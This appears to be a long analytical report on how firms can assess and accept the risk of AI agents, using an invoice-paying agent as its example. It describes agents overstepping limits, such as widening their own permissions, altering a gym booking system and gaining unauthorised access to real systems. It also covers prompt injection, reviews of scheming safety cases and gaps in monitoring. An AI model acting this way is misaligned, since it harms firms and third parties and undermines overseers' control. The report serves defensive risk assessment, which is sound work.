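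METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Firms that use agents could keep a smaller log of the same kind. It should include near misses, such as a blocked payment or an agent that tried to widen its own permissions, because these happen more often than losses and the firm can learn from them before a disaster occurs.

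## What official guidance, certificates and insurance attest

A firm usually has to decide about an agent before its own incident log becomes useful, which takes months. Until then, it relies on outsiders such as government agencies that publish advice, auditors who sign certificates and insurers that sell policies. Few of these outsiders have observed the agent doing the firm's work.

### The five-country guidance

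In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be cut back or dropped instead of automated.

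They sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege**: an agent has more access than its job needs, and anyone who compromises it inherits that access.
- **Design and configuration**: the system is set up badly, for example by checking permissions once at start-up and relying on the old answer afterwards.
- **Behaviour**: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. One told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.
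- **Structural**: a fault spreads through connected agents and tools, as when one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it.
- **Accountability**: a chain of agents approves a wrong payment, and nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused it.

The risk categories overlap. In the agencies' example of a privilege risk, a procurement agent has access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to approve payments, and the logs look legitimate. This is also a structural and an accountability failure. The list is therefore more useful for prompting questions in a design review than for classifying incidents.

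The invoice agent hardly fits the agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, since it reads the accounts and moves money. A firm that took this advice literally would let the agent match invoices to orders and draft payments, but have a person send the money. The limit is best read as a starting point, because the agencies also recommend expanding access and autonomy in phases. Some of their other advice makes sense only for agents that do more serious work, such as the recommendation that several agents and a person agree on high-stakes actions.

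The agencies are cautious because they don't trust the available tests. Results can shift with small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. In their view, these gaps make "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible". Until methods and standards mature, they want firms to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For the invoice agent, that could mean holding payments overnight so that somebody can cancel them, even though suppliers would wait a day longer.

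A case from August shows why reversibility deserves that priority. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. Booking a gym class is a low-risk task, but the assistant caused harm because of what it was able to change. A firm that assesses only the risk of the task will miss this, so it should also assess the risk of the access it gives the agent.

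The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices without ranking them or giving evidence of how much each one helps. They list enforced controls, such as credentials that expire, alongside advisory checks, such as injection filters and a second agent that reviews new tasks. A firm with two security staff can't adopt every practice and should start with the enforced controls.

### Singapore's framework and its advice on OpenClaw

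Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA has since revised the framework, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), to version 1.5 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends that firms assess and limit risks in advance, make people accountable, apply technical controls and prepare the staff who use agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* places it among the country's non-binding guidelines.

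IMDA concentrates on the agent, whereas the five countries restrict the task. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps). Risk depends on both, and on whether the actions can be reversed. A firm can make a sensitive task more acceptable by narrowing either the action-space or the autonomy. It might let an agent plan freely but only read records, or let it make payments but only by a fixed procedure. This approach is more flexible than a rule about low-risk tasks, but easier to abuse because the firm assesses its own agent.

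IMDA also accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent when a firm has many. It recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints and regularly auditing whether approvers are still paying attention, for example by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. If a reviewer approves 200 payments in a row at two seconds each, the firm can tell that its approval step isn't working before a theft occurs.

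The May case study applies the framework to one product, OpenClaw. IMDA offers its advice to support safe experiments with such agents, not to discourage their use. But it advises against running the open-source form of OpenClaw in mission-critical environments, because the software is experimental and unhardened. Mission-critical environments, for IMDA, include core production systems, systems that must always be available and systems that handle sensitive data. It thinks these need enterprise-grade products with built-in identity management, policy enforcement and data governance.

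It also asks firms to set pass and fail criteria before deployment, and to strengthen safeguards as an agent moves from a developer's experiment to internal use and then to dealing with the public.

The case study lists financial transactions among the actions a person should review. The framework describes a lighter arrangement in which a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. The invoice agent's £2,000 limit follows that pattern. A firm running OpenClaw with its ordinary settings should follow the case study.

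"Enterprise-grade" describes a list of features, and a product can have them all without being secure. IBM's testers broke into two products built by commercial developers. A buyer still needs evidence that a product's identity management and policy enforcement work.

### Bans

Some organisations decided they could not supervise OpenClaw well enough even for experiments. In February 2026 the Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told staff they were restricting its use at work, according to fnnews (2026). Kakao said it was protecting the company's information assets on its internal network and work devices. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, quoting Wired, reports that a Meta executive threatened to fire team members who put OpenClaw on their usual work machines. That threat applied to one team and does not show that Meta banned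 the product. The head of a startup with 20 employees called the software "unvetted and high-risk for our environment".

The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes notices that warned Chinese government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees also could not install it on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices only required prior approval. The report links the restrictions to OpenClaw's broad access to private data, its ability to communicate externally, and Beijing's view of data as a matter of national security.

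In effect, China banned OpenClaw where a leak would hurt the state but encouraged its use elsewhere. Several local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built on it, and Tencent and others were releasing their own versions. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published advice on using OpenClaw securely in the same period.

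US banks have combined the approaches in another way. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which also relies on unnamed sources, reports that banks block outside companies' agents from operating in customer accounts but use agents of their own. After the Hugging Face break-in, several banks separated their agents from critical systems, limited how long they can keep working and cut off their access to passwords and records. One source also described backup plans to keep operations running if a bank has to shut an agent down. Firms easily forget this last step, but nobody will want to press the stop button if the payments department can't work without the agent.

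A ban suits a firm that cannot yet see what the agent does or limit what it reaches. Most firms were in that position in February 2026, when OpenClaw had only just begun to require authentication. Containment suits a firm that wants to learn and can limit the harm from a mistake. Managed adoption is appropriate when the benefit of the work justifies the cost of the controls and somebody has the authority to run them.

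A ban on a product weakens over time. It covers only that product, so staff can still build agents inside software the firm has already approved, and the product may have changed since the firm rejected it. A firm that bans a product should set a date to reassess it.

### NIST's unfinished work

NIST, the US standards institute, writes guidance that American auditors and buyers often treat as the reference. It has several projects on agents, most of them unfinished. The law firm Pillsbury describes an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers interoperability, identity and security controls, with public comment periods that ended in March and April 2026. NIST is also preparing "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. In August, NIST still listed the overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed.

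Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published in late October, is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. The draft should help testers and vendors use terms consistently, but it doesn't set a level of security for products to meet.

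The most concrete document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026. US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to firms that deploy such agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies or controls. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it covers overreach but not prompt injection.

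Some of the practices address what went wrong in the summer. One is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. Another is to verify containment before letting agents resume, which OpenAI failed to do in July. A firm can add both to its incident plan today. But a vendor's claim to be "NIST-compliant" for agents means very little, because NIST's agent-specific material consists of drafts, proposals and voluntary practices. The buyer should ask which document the vendor means.

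### Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system for each high-risk AI system. Under paragraph 5, the residual risk left after the measures are in place must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.

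Most office agents fall outside this duty. The high-risk list covers uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and operating critical infrastructure, along with AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. Paying invoices is not normally on it. The duty falls on the provider, but a firm can become one unintentionally. If it uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it changes the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and the Act then treats the firm as the provider.

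The Act as passed in 2024 applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A firm with a high-risk agent should take its deadline from the current amended text, not from a summary written before the change.

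Where Article 9(5) applies, it creates a legal duty to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and to be able to show how that judgement was made, but it sets no number or test for acceptable risk. It also concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider could comply in full even if its agent could still email a firm's bank reconciliation to a stranger.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

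A vendor selling an agent will often answer security questions with a certificate. The three that buyers are most likely to see differ a lot in how close the examiner gets to the agent:

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner tests | Controls over a system that the vendor describes | The vendor's way of managing AI risks | An agent's safeguards and the policies around them |
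| Who examines | An independent accounting firm | A certification body | An auditor, with technical testers |
| How often | Usually every year | Every three years, with yearly check-ups | Every year, with tests at least quarterly |
| Adaptive attacks | Not required | Not required | Adversarial tests required; ask whether the attacks adapt |

SOC 2 is a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often between three and twelve months, and is much more useful. The auditor always examines security and can optionally examine availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of processing.

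The vendor chooses the controls and writes the description of the system, so a careful buyer reads the description first. It may cover the vendor's cloud service but leave out the agent or the company that supplies the model. The report also normally lists controls that the customer has to operate. For an agent, these may include the most important ones, such as the limit on outbound access that customers of Claude Managed Agents have to switch on themselves.

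An auditor tests whether a control operated as described, not whether it can stop an attacker. The list of permitted commands failed to stop IBM's team from breaking into the coding assistant, yet an auditor could have correctly confirmed that the list existed, that somebody reviewed it and that the software applied it.

Auditors also work from samples. If a vendor skipped approval for 11% of its new connectors, an auditor who checked 25 of them would still find nothing wrong about one time in 20. That risk of error is acceptable for most accounting purposes, but an attacker needs only one unapproved connector.

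ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. It requires the organisation to assess its AI risks and their effects on people, decide how to treat them, and get designated managers to accept the remaining risks. Auditors check that the organisation follows this process. The certificate is a decent sign that a vendor has a risk owner, which most firms in Gravitee's survey lacked. A buyer can learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular agent would resist a given malicious email, because a vendor can follow the process and still accept a risk that the buyer would have refused.

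AIUC-1 is newer and deals much more directly with AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, data protection, accountability and harm to society. Testers attack the agent itself, and the vendor has to repeat the tests at least every quarter to keep the certificate. Quarterly testing matters because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent at any time, which can greatly change how often attacks succeed.

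"Adversarial testing" can mean anything from running a fixed list of known injections to having a skilled person keep rewriting the attack. The difference is large, as the AutoDojo results for the PIGuard filter showed. A buyer should ask for the test results behind an AIUC-1 certificate, including the number of attempts per task, whether the testers knew how the safeguards worked and whether they revised attacks that failed. A company that promotes a certificate also has a conflict of interest, because it gains when more vendors pass. Selling insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, but only if it carries part of the losses.

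OpenClaw shows a limit that all three share. When a firm installs OpenClaw on a rented server, the hosting company may have a SOC 2 report, but that report covers the data centre. Nobody has certified the agent with the tools, skills and permissions the firm has given it.

### What insurance covers

Ordinary business policies predate agents, and the same agent can cause losses that fall under different policies or under none. Take three things that could go wrong with the invoice agent:

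- An injected email makes it send a supplier's prices to a competitor. A cyber policy usually responds to unauthorised access or disclosure, but the insurer may argue that nobody broke in, because the agent used a valid credential and had permission to send mail.
- A dishonest supplier persuades it to pay for goods that never arrived. Crime policies often cover payments that an employee makes after being deceived. Whether software counts as an employee depends on the wording, and cover for this kind of fraud often has a low limit.
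- It renews a contract that nobody asked it to renew. There was no intruder and no fraud, so probably neither policy pays.

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI, and some have started to exclude it explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard wordings that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Exclusions in policies for professional errors or directors' liability would matter more for the invoice agent, because general liability mainly covers injury, damaged property and harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for those professional and directors' policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

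Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs markedly worse than it did at the start. Such a policy could pay if an agent's accuracy fell, but might not if the agent was poor from the first day. Before buying a policy, a firm should send the insurer its three or four worst cases in writing and ask which of them the policy would cover. The answers will show which losses the firm has to prevent or bear itself.

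### What a premium reveals

An insurer has money at stake when it prices a risk, but the premium is only a rough measure of that risk, even in a mature market. Suppose an insurer charges £3,000 a year for up to £100,000 of cover on the invoice agent, with the firm paying the first £25,000 of any loss. If the insurer expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, it expects this policy to cost it £1,800 a year. That would fit a 1.8% chance of paying the full £100,000 or an 18% chance of paying £10,000, and the firm cannot tell which from the premium.

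The premium also does not reflect the first £25,000 of a loss, which the firm pays itself, or any loss left after the insurer has paid its maximum of £100,000. The agent can pay out almost £20,000 in a day, so the firm would bear the whole loss from a theft that it noticed the same evening. If the theft went unnoticed for 54 days and cost nearly £1.1 million, the insurer would pay £100,000 and the firm would bear the rest.

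Insurers have little claims history for agents, so they rely heavily on judgement to set prices. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims in a week, and an insurer may charge more or refuse cover for that reason even if a firm's agent is well run. Conversely, a policy that covers agents at no extra charge may only mean that the insurer has not considered them yet.

The conditions of an insurance quote are often more useful to a firm than the price. If an insurer will cover the agent only when a separate system checks bank details, or gives a discount for a lower daily limit, the firm learns which controls a sceptical outsider thinks are worth money. It also learns which controls it must maintain, since the insurer may refuse a claim if a required one has lapsed.

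### What is left for the firm to show

An attestation is good evidence that a process or control existed when somebody examined it. This saves buyers work, because few firms could audit a vendor's hiring, backups and access reviews themselves. SOC 2 reports are common enough that a buyer should ask why a large vendor doesn't have one.

The attestation does not cover changes made since the examination, or show whether the control would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. A firm can partly address the first gap with a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing the model, the default permissions or the list of tools. To address the second, it needs the results of attacks on the version it will run. The firm also needs to test its own part of the system, because the £2,000 limit per payment, the list of approved suppliers and the overnight hold are all in its own payment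 system, which no vendor's auditor has examined.

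## What evidence would justify accepting the remaining risk

Nobody else will examine the firm's own part of the system, so the firm has to build its own argument that the agent is safe enough, and somebody has to judge that argument. Suppose the firm now wants the invoice agent to handle all 50,000 of its invoices a year, about 200 each working day, most of them small. The payment system would drop the limit of ten payments a day, keep the limit of £2,000 per payment, and cap the agent's total at £20,000 a day. It would also hold every payment overnight so that a clerk can compare it with the delivery records in the morning.

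### What the risk owner signs

The risk owner, who might be the finance director, accepts the risk of a stated use, such as "paying invoices under £2,000 from approved suppliers against open purchase orders, with this model and these tools". If someone later asks the agent to chase debts, the acceptance does not cover that use.

The director should set the tolerance before testing starts. Otherwise, a team that finds three wrong payments can decide that two of them were not harmful, or that three was always a reasonable number. Restarting the count after each failure can also let an unsafe agent pass. Suppose an agent makes one harmful error in 10,000 tasks on average. It has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without one. But if the team makes a small fix after each failure and starts again, the agent has about a 50% chance of passing within 14 tries, even if none of the fixes work.

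The firm also needs to compare its tolerance with the errors its staff already make, because the work carries risk whoever does it. Suppose the firm audits 2,000 invoices that staff paid last year and finds four wrong payments, which suggests about 100 wrong payments a year. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 27 to 256. If each error costs £100 on average after recoveries, 100 errors cost £10,000 a year. The director might set the same figure as the tolerance for the agent's errors.

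*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such comparisons are weakened because many of the people and systems used as the baseline were never formally certified. The pattern of errors can also differ. Clerks make scattered mistakes, while an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice format may misread it every time.

The director should also compare the agent with ordinary software, and with not doing the work at all. If software using simple matching rules can pay 45,000 of the 50,000 invoices, the firm needs the agent only for the other 5,000, and needs much less evidence to justify using it.

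Finally, the acceptance needs an expiry date and a list of events that reopen it sooner. These should be events that anyone can verify, such as a new model version, rather than judgements such as "a significant increase in risk".

### Harm to people who did not sign

The finance director can accept the loss of the firm's own £10,000, but an agent can also harm people outside the firm who haven't agreed to the risk and may never learn that an agent was involved. For example, it might leak a supplier's prices to a competitor, or wrongly reject a sole trader's invoice and leave them unable to pay the rent.

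In *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on robots that keep learning after release, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that the risk left after all available safeguards may still be unacceptable to society. They say the remaining risk must be limited and justified, and its assessment must stay open to revision. A developer does not meet any of these conditions merely by doing everything possible, and neither does a firm. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make a related judgement.

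A firm can't ask every supplier to sign off on the risk, but it can set a separate, stricter tolerance for harm to others. It could deny the agent access to competing suppliers' prices, tell suppliers that an agent handles their invoices, give them a person to complain to, and promise to compensate them for late payments the agent causes. The firm probably shouldn't accept a risk on suppliers' behalf if it would be embarrassed to tell them about it.

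### An assurance case for the invoice agent

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. The writer of an assurance case breaks the main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each and explains why the evidence supports it. Reviewers then look for defeaters, findings that would show a claim to be false or leave it unsupported.

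For the invoice agent, the main claim is that the firm can run it for the stated use within the director's tolerance. It rests on four others:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced controls bound the maximum loss | A list of every route by which the agent can move money or data, with the limit on each, and a refused test request just above each limit | A route without a limit, such as permission to edit suppliers' bank details |
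| Those controls withstand adaptive attack | Skilled testers who know the design, dictate the agent's tool calls and revise failed attempts cannot exceed a limit | One payment to an unlisted account, or one change to the agent's own policy or log |
| Errors without an attacker are rare enough | Enough clean runs on representative invoices, each checked against the right answer | More errors than the tolerance allows, or a common kind of invoice missing from the test |
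| Staff detect and reverse failures in time | Planted errors that the clerk catches, and timed drills in stopping the agent and recalling a payment | A planted error that leaves the bank before anyone notices |

The firm can work out the bound on loss mostly from the system's design and simple arithmetic. No more than £20,000 can leave in a day, and the clerk sees each payment before it goes. The bound does not cover leaked data, which the firm can't recall, so the list of routes has to include email replies and web forms as well as payments.

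The attack test should assume that the attacker already controls the model, as with Alhindi's script on seL4. Testers can then spend their time on the controls instead of looking for an email that persuades the model. The system should pass only if no attack succeeds, because an attacker can reuse one working route every day. A clean result shows only that these testers found nothing in the time they had, so the firm should record who they were, what they knew and how long they spent. An attacker can also still misuse the agent within its limits. For example, only the clerk's check against the delivery records would stop an invoice for goods that never arrived.

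### How many clean runs the firm needs

Whether errors are rare enough is a statistical question, and the usual answer demands more testing than people expect. Let *p* be the chance that one run causes a harmful event. As with repeated attacks, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean test at the usual 95% level, set this equal to 5%:

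(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

At 50,000 tasks a year, the firm can expect less than one harmful event a year only if the rate is below one in 50,000. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 runs without a harmful event, or three years of its invoices. A single harmful event during the test would raise the requirement to about 237,000 runs, because the 95% upper bound on the rate after one event in *n* runs is about 4.74/*n*.

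A good agent can also fail such a test. An agent that causes a harmful event once in 100,000 runs on average, half the rate the director would tolerate, has only a 22% chance of completing 150,000 runs without one. A firm that insisted on this test would reject most agents with that rate, even though it would be happy to use them.

### How a cap on each loss reduces the testing

The director's tolerance is £10,000 a year, and a number of events matters only because of what they cost. If the agent handles *N* tasks a year and no error can cost more than a cap *C*, then

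expected annual loss ≤ *N* × *p* × *C*

The lower the cap, the more errors the firm can afford, and the fewer clean runs it needs:

| Cap on each loss | Errors a year that would cost £10,000 | Highest tolerable error rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| £2,000 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| £200 | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Lowering the cap from £10,000 to £200 therefore saves 147,000 test runs. Without a cap, no number of clean runs is enough, because one error could cost any amount.

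The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every error costs the full cap, when most of the invoices are small. Using the average cost of past errors instead could underestimate the risk, because a few rare failures can dominate the total. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026) examined 25,400 sessions of coding agents at Apollo Research and found that the costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes, and the costliest 10% for 57%.

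Two mathematical curves fit those costs best, but their predictions differ greatly for larger numbers of sessions. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and $760,000 under the other. A firm with a few thousand test runs cannot tell which curve its own agent follows. An enforced cap makes this much less important, because it limits the cost of any session to a known amount.

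Scheurer and colleagues also warn that total harm can grow while misbehaviour becomes rarer, if developers mostly remove common failures that do little harm. A supplier's chart of falling error rates is therefore poor evidence that losses are falling unless it also shows how severe the errors were.

The clerk's morning check can reduce the testing further. Suppose the firm plants 60 wrong payments over several weeks and the clerk catches them all. By the same rule, the clerk misses at most 3/60, or 5%, of such errors. With a £2,000 cap, the tolerable error rate for the agent then rises from one in 10,000 to one in 500. The number of clean runs needed falls from 30,000 to 1,500, which saves much more work than planting the errors takes. Combining two 95% bounds leaves the firm at least 90% confident in the result.

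Testing with planted errors works only if they are about as hard to spot as the agent's real errors. An invoice that fools the agent because the delivery record is wrong will fool the clerk too. The firm should copy its planted errors from mistakes that got past its staff in earlier years, rather than invent obvious ones.

### When the bound does not hold

The bound of 3/*n* assumes the runs are independent. If 150,000 test invoices come from 300 suppliers, and the agent either reads a supplier's format correctly or doesn't, the firm has in effect tested 300 cases. If it finds no errors, it has shown only that the agent misreads fewer than about 1% of formats, and 1% of 50,000 invoices a year is 500.

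The runs also have to be representative. Staff have already handled archived invoices and may have corrected or thrown away the difficult ones. A firm gets better evidence by letting the agent draft payments for live invoices while people continue to make the real decisions.

A run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed any harm. If the checks catch only a share *d* of harmful events, the firm needs 1/*d* times as many runs. Different tests found that Claude Code's reviewer missed 17% and 81% of errors. At those rates, the 150,000 runs would become about 181,000 and 790,000 respectively.

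Even a careful search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth case, from January, in those transcripts. If that had been the only case, the first scan would have found none.

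The bound does not apply to an adaptive attacker, because it covers only future invoices that resemble the tested ones, and an attacker looks for one that does not. Suppose the agent obeys one strange wording in a million. That wording would probably never appear in 150,000 ordinary invoices, but an attacker who finds it by testing a private copy of the agent can then send it to the firm. The formula for repeated attempts can describe an attacker who guesses blindly, but not one who already knows a wording that works. The assurance case therefore relies on caps and attack tests for security, and uses clean runs only as evidence about honest mistakes.

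A model update also invalidates the bound, because the clean runs tested only the old model. The new one may be better on average but worse at reading credit notes. A three-year test would outlast several generations of models. Lee and colleagues list updates outside the system owner's control among the main reasons traditional safety cases fit AI badly, since those cases assume the approved configuration stays fixed.

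### What reviewers found in developers' arguments

Few firms have published an assurance case for an office agent, but AI developers have published similar arguments about much larger risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely. The report also discusses its own limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

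Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

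The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither.

An argument can therefore reach a true conclusion for the wrong reason, which matters when conditions change. If the risk is low because the models are weak, each stronger model raises it. Similarly, the firm may be crediting its injection classifier for the invoice agent never having paid the wrong account, when the real reason is that no criminal has tried to make it do so.

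In early November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If experts with extensive access can't settle whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a firm should define the conditions for reopening its decision clearly enough to leave little room for dispute.

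Outsiders may be unable to check the reviewers either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers must take much of the reasoning on trust. A firm that reviews its own agent has an advantage here because its director can see all the evidence.

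### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) was harsher. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. DeepMind said a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that Gemini fell short.

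The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but several of the basics were missing:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition.
- It did not specify whether the assured system was the bare model or also included tools, memory and guardrails.
- The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
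- Nothing stated how long the conclusion would remain valid, although DeepMind was working to improve some of the very abilities whose absence made the model safe.

DeepMind listed some doubts about its own argument but concluded that the case would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but it neither quantified them nor explained why. A director who signed a similar document for the invoice agent would be accepting an unknown amount of risk.

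The reviewers also challenged the theory behind the case by looking for severe harm that required no stealth. In 2012, faulty software released by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything, but the software had access to a privileged route and the ordinary controls failed. The invoice agent is closer to Knight Capital's software than to a scheming model, which is a good reason to put more effort into its daily cap than into examining its motives.

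Barrett and colleagues asked whether each test result would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked stealth ability in real deployment. A firm can ask the same question about its own tests. For example, passing a test of 200 tidy invoices is very little evidence that an agent is careful if a careless agent would also have passed.

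Some of this criticism may be too strict. The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a fault specific to DeepMind.

### Whether assurance cases suit general-purpose AI

Traditional safety cases work well for systems that engineers design to a specification. Lee and colleagues explain that these systems behave predictably, so engineers can list the ways they might fail and argue that they have dealt with each one. But developers discover much of what a general-purpose model can do only after training it, and its behaviour changes with the prompt and the tools around it. Lee and colleagues propose adapting safety cases by using reusable templates and claims tied to measurements that the owner keeps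 updating.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI developers tend to build the model first, then argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong with it. At worst, this produces what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision somebody has already made.

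Others doubt the safety case method itself. Feakins and colleagues report Greenblatt's argument that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that this misreads established practice, in which the case stays under review until the system is retired. They describe the prescribed practice correctly, but a busy firm could easily stop testing anyway.

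Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, raises a more practical objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anybody to verify or disprove. In Cotra's view, auditing a structured argument would be premature until much more concrete evidence is published, in enough detail for outside scientists to draw their own conclusions.

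These objections are persuasive against the claim that a general-purpose model is safe. They are weaker against the case for the invoice agent, because most of that case concerns a payment system, a network proxy and a clerk, all of which engineers and accountants already know how to test. Only the claim about honest errors depends on the model's behaviour, and for invoices the firm usually has a correct answer to compare with the agent's. The objections would apply fully to a firm that wanted to give an agent a director's whole inbox, because it could not list the tasks or cap the harm from a bad email.

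Safety and security have historically been separate fields with separate kinds of case, as Feakins and colleagues point out, and the invoice agent needs both. Evidence about accidents gets stronger with each month that passes without an incident, while evidence about attacks gets weaker because attackers keep learning new methods.

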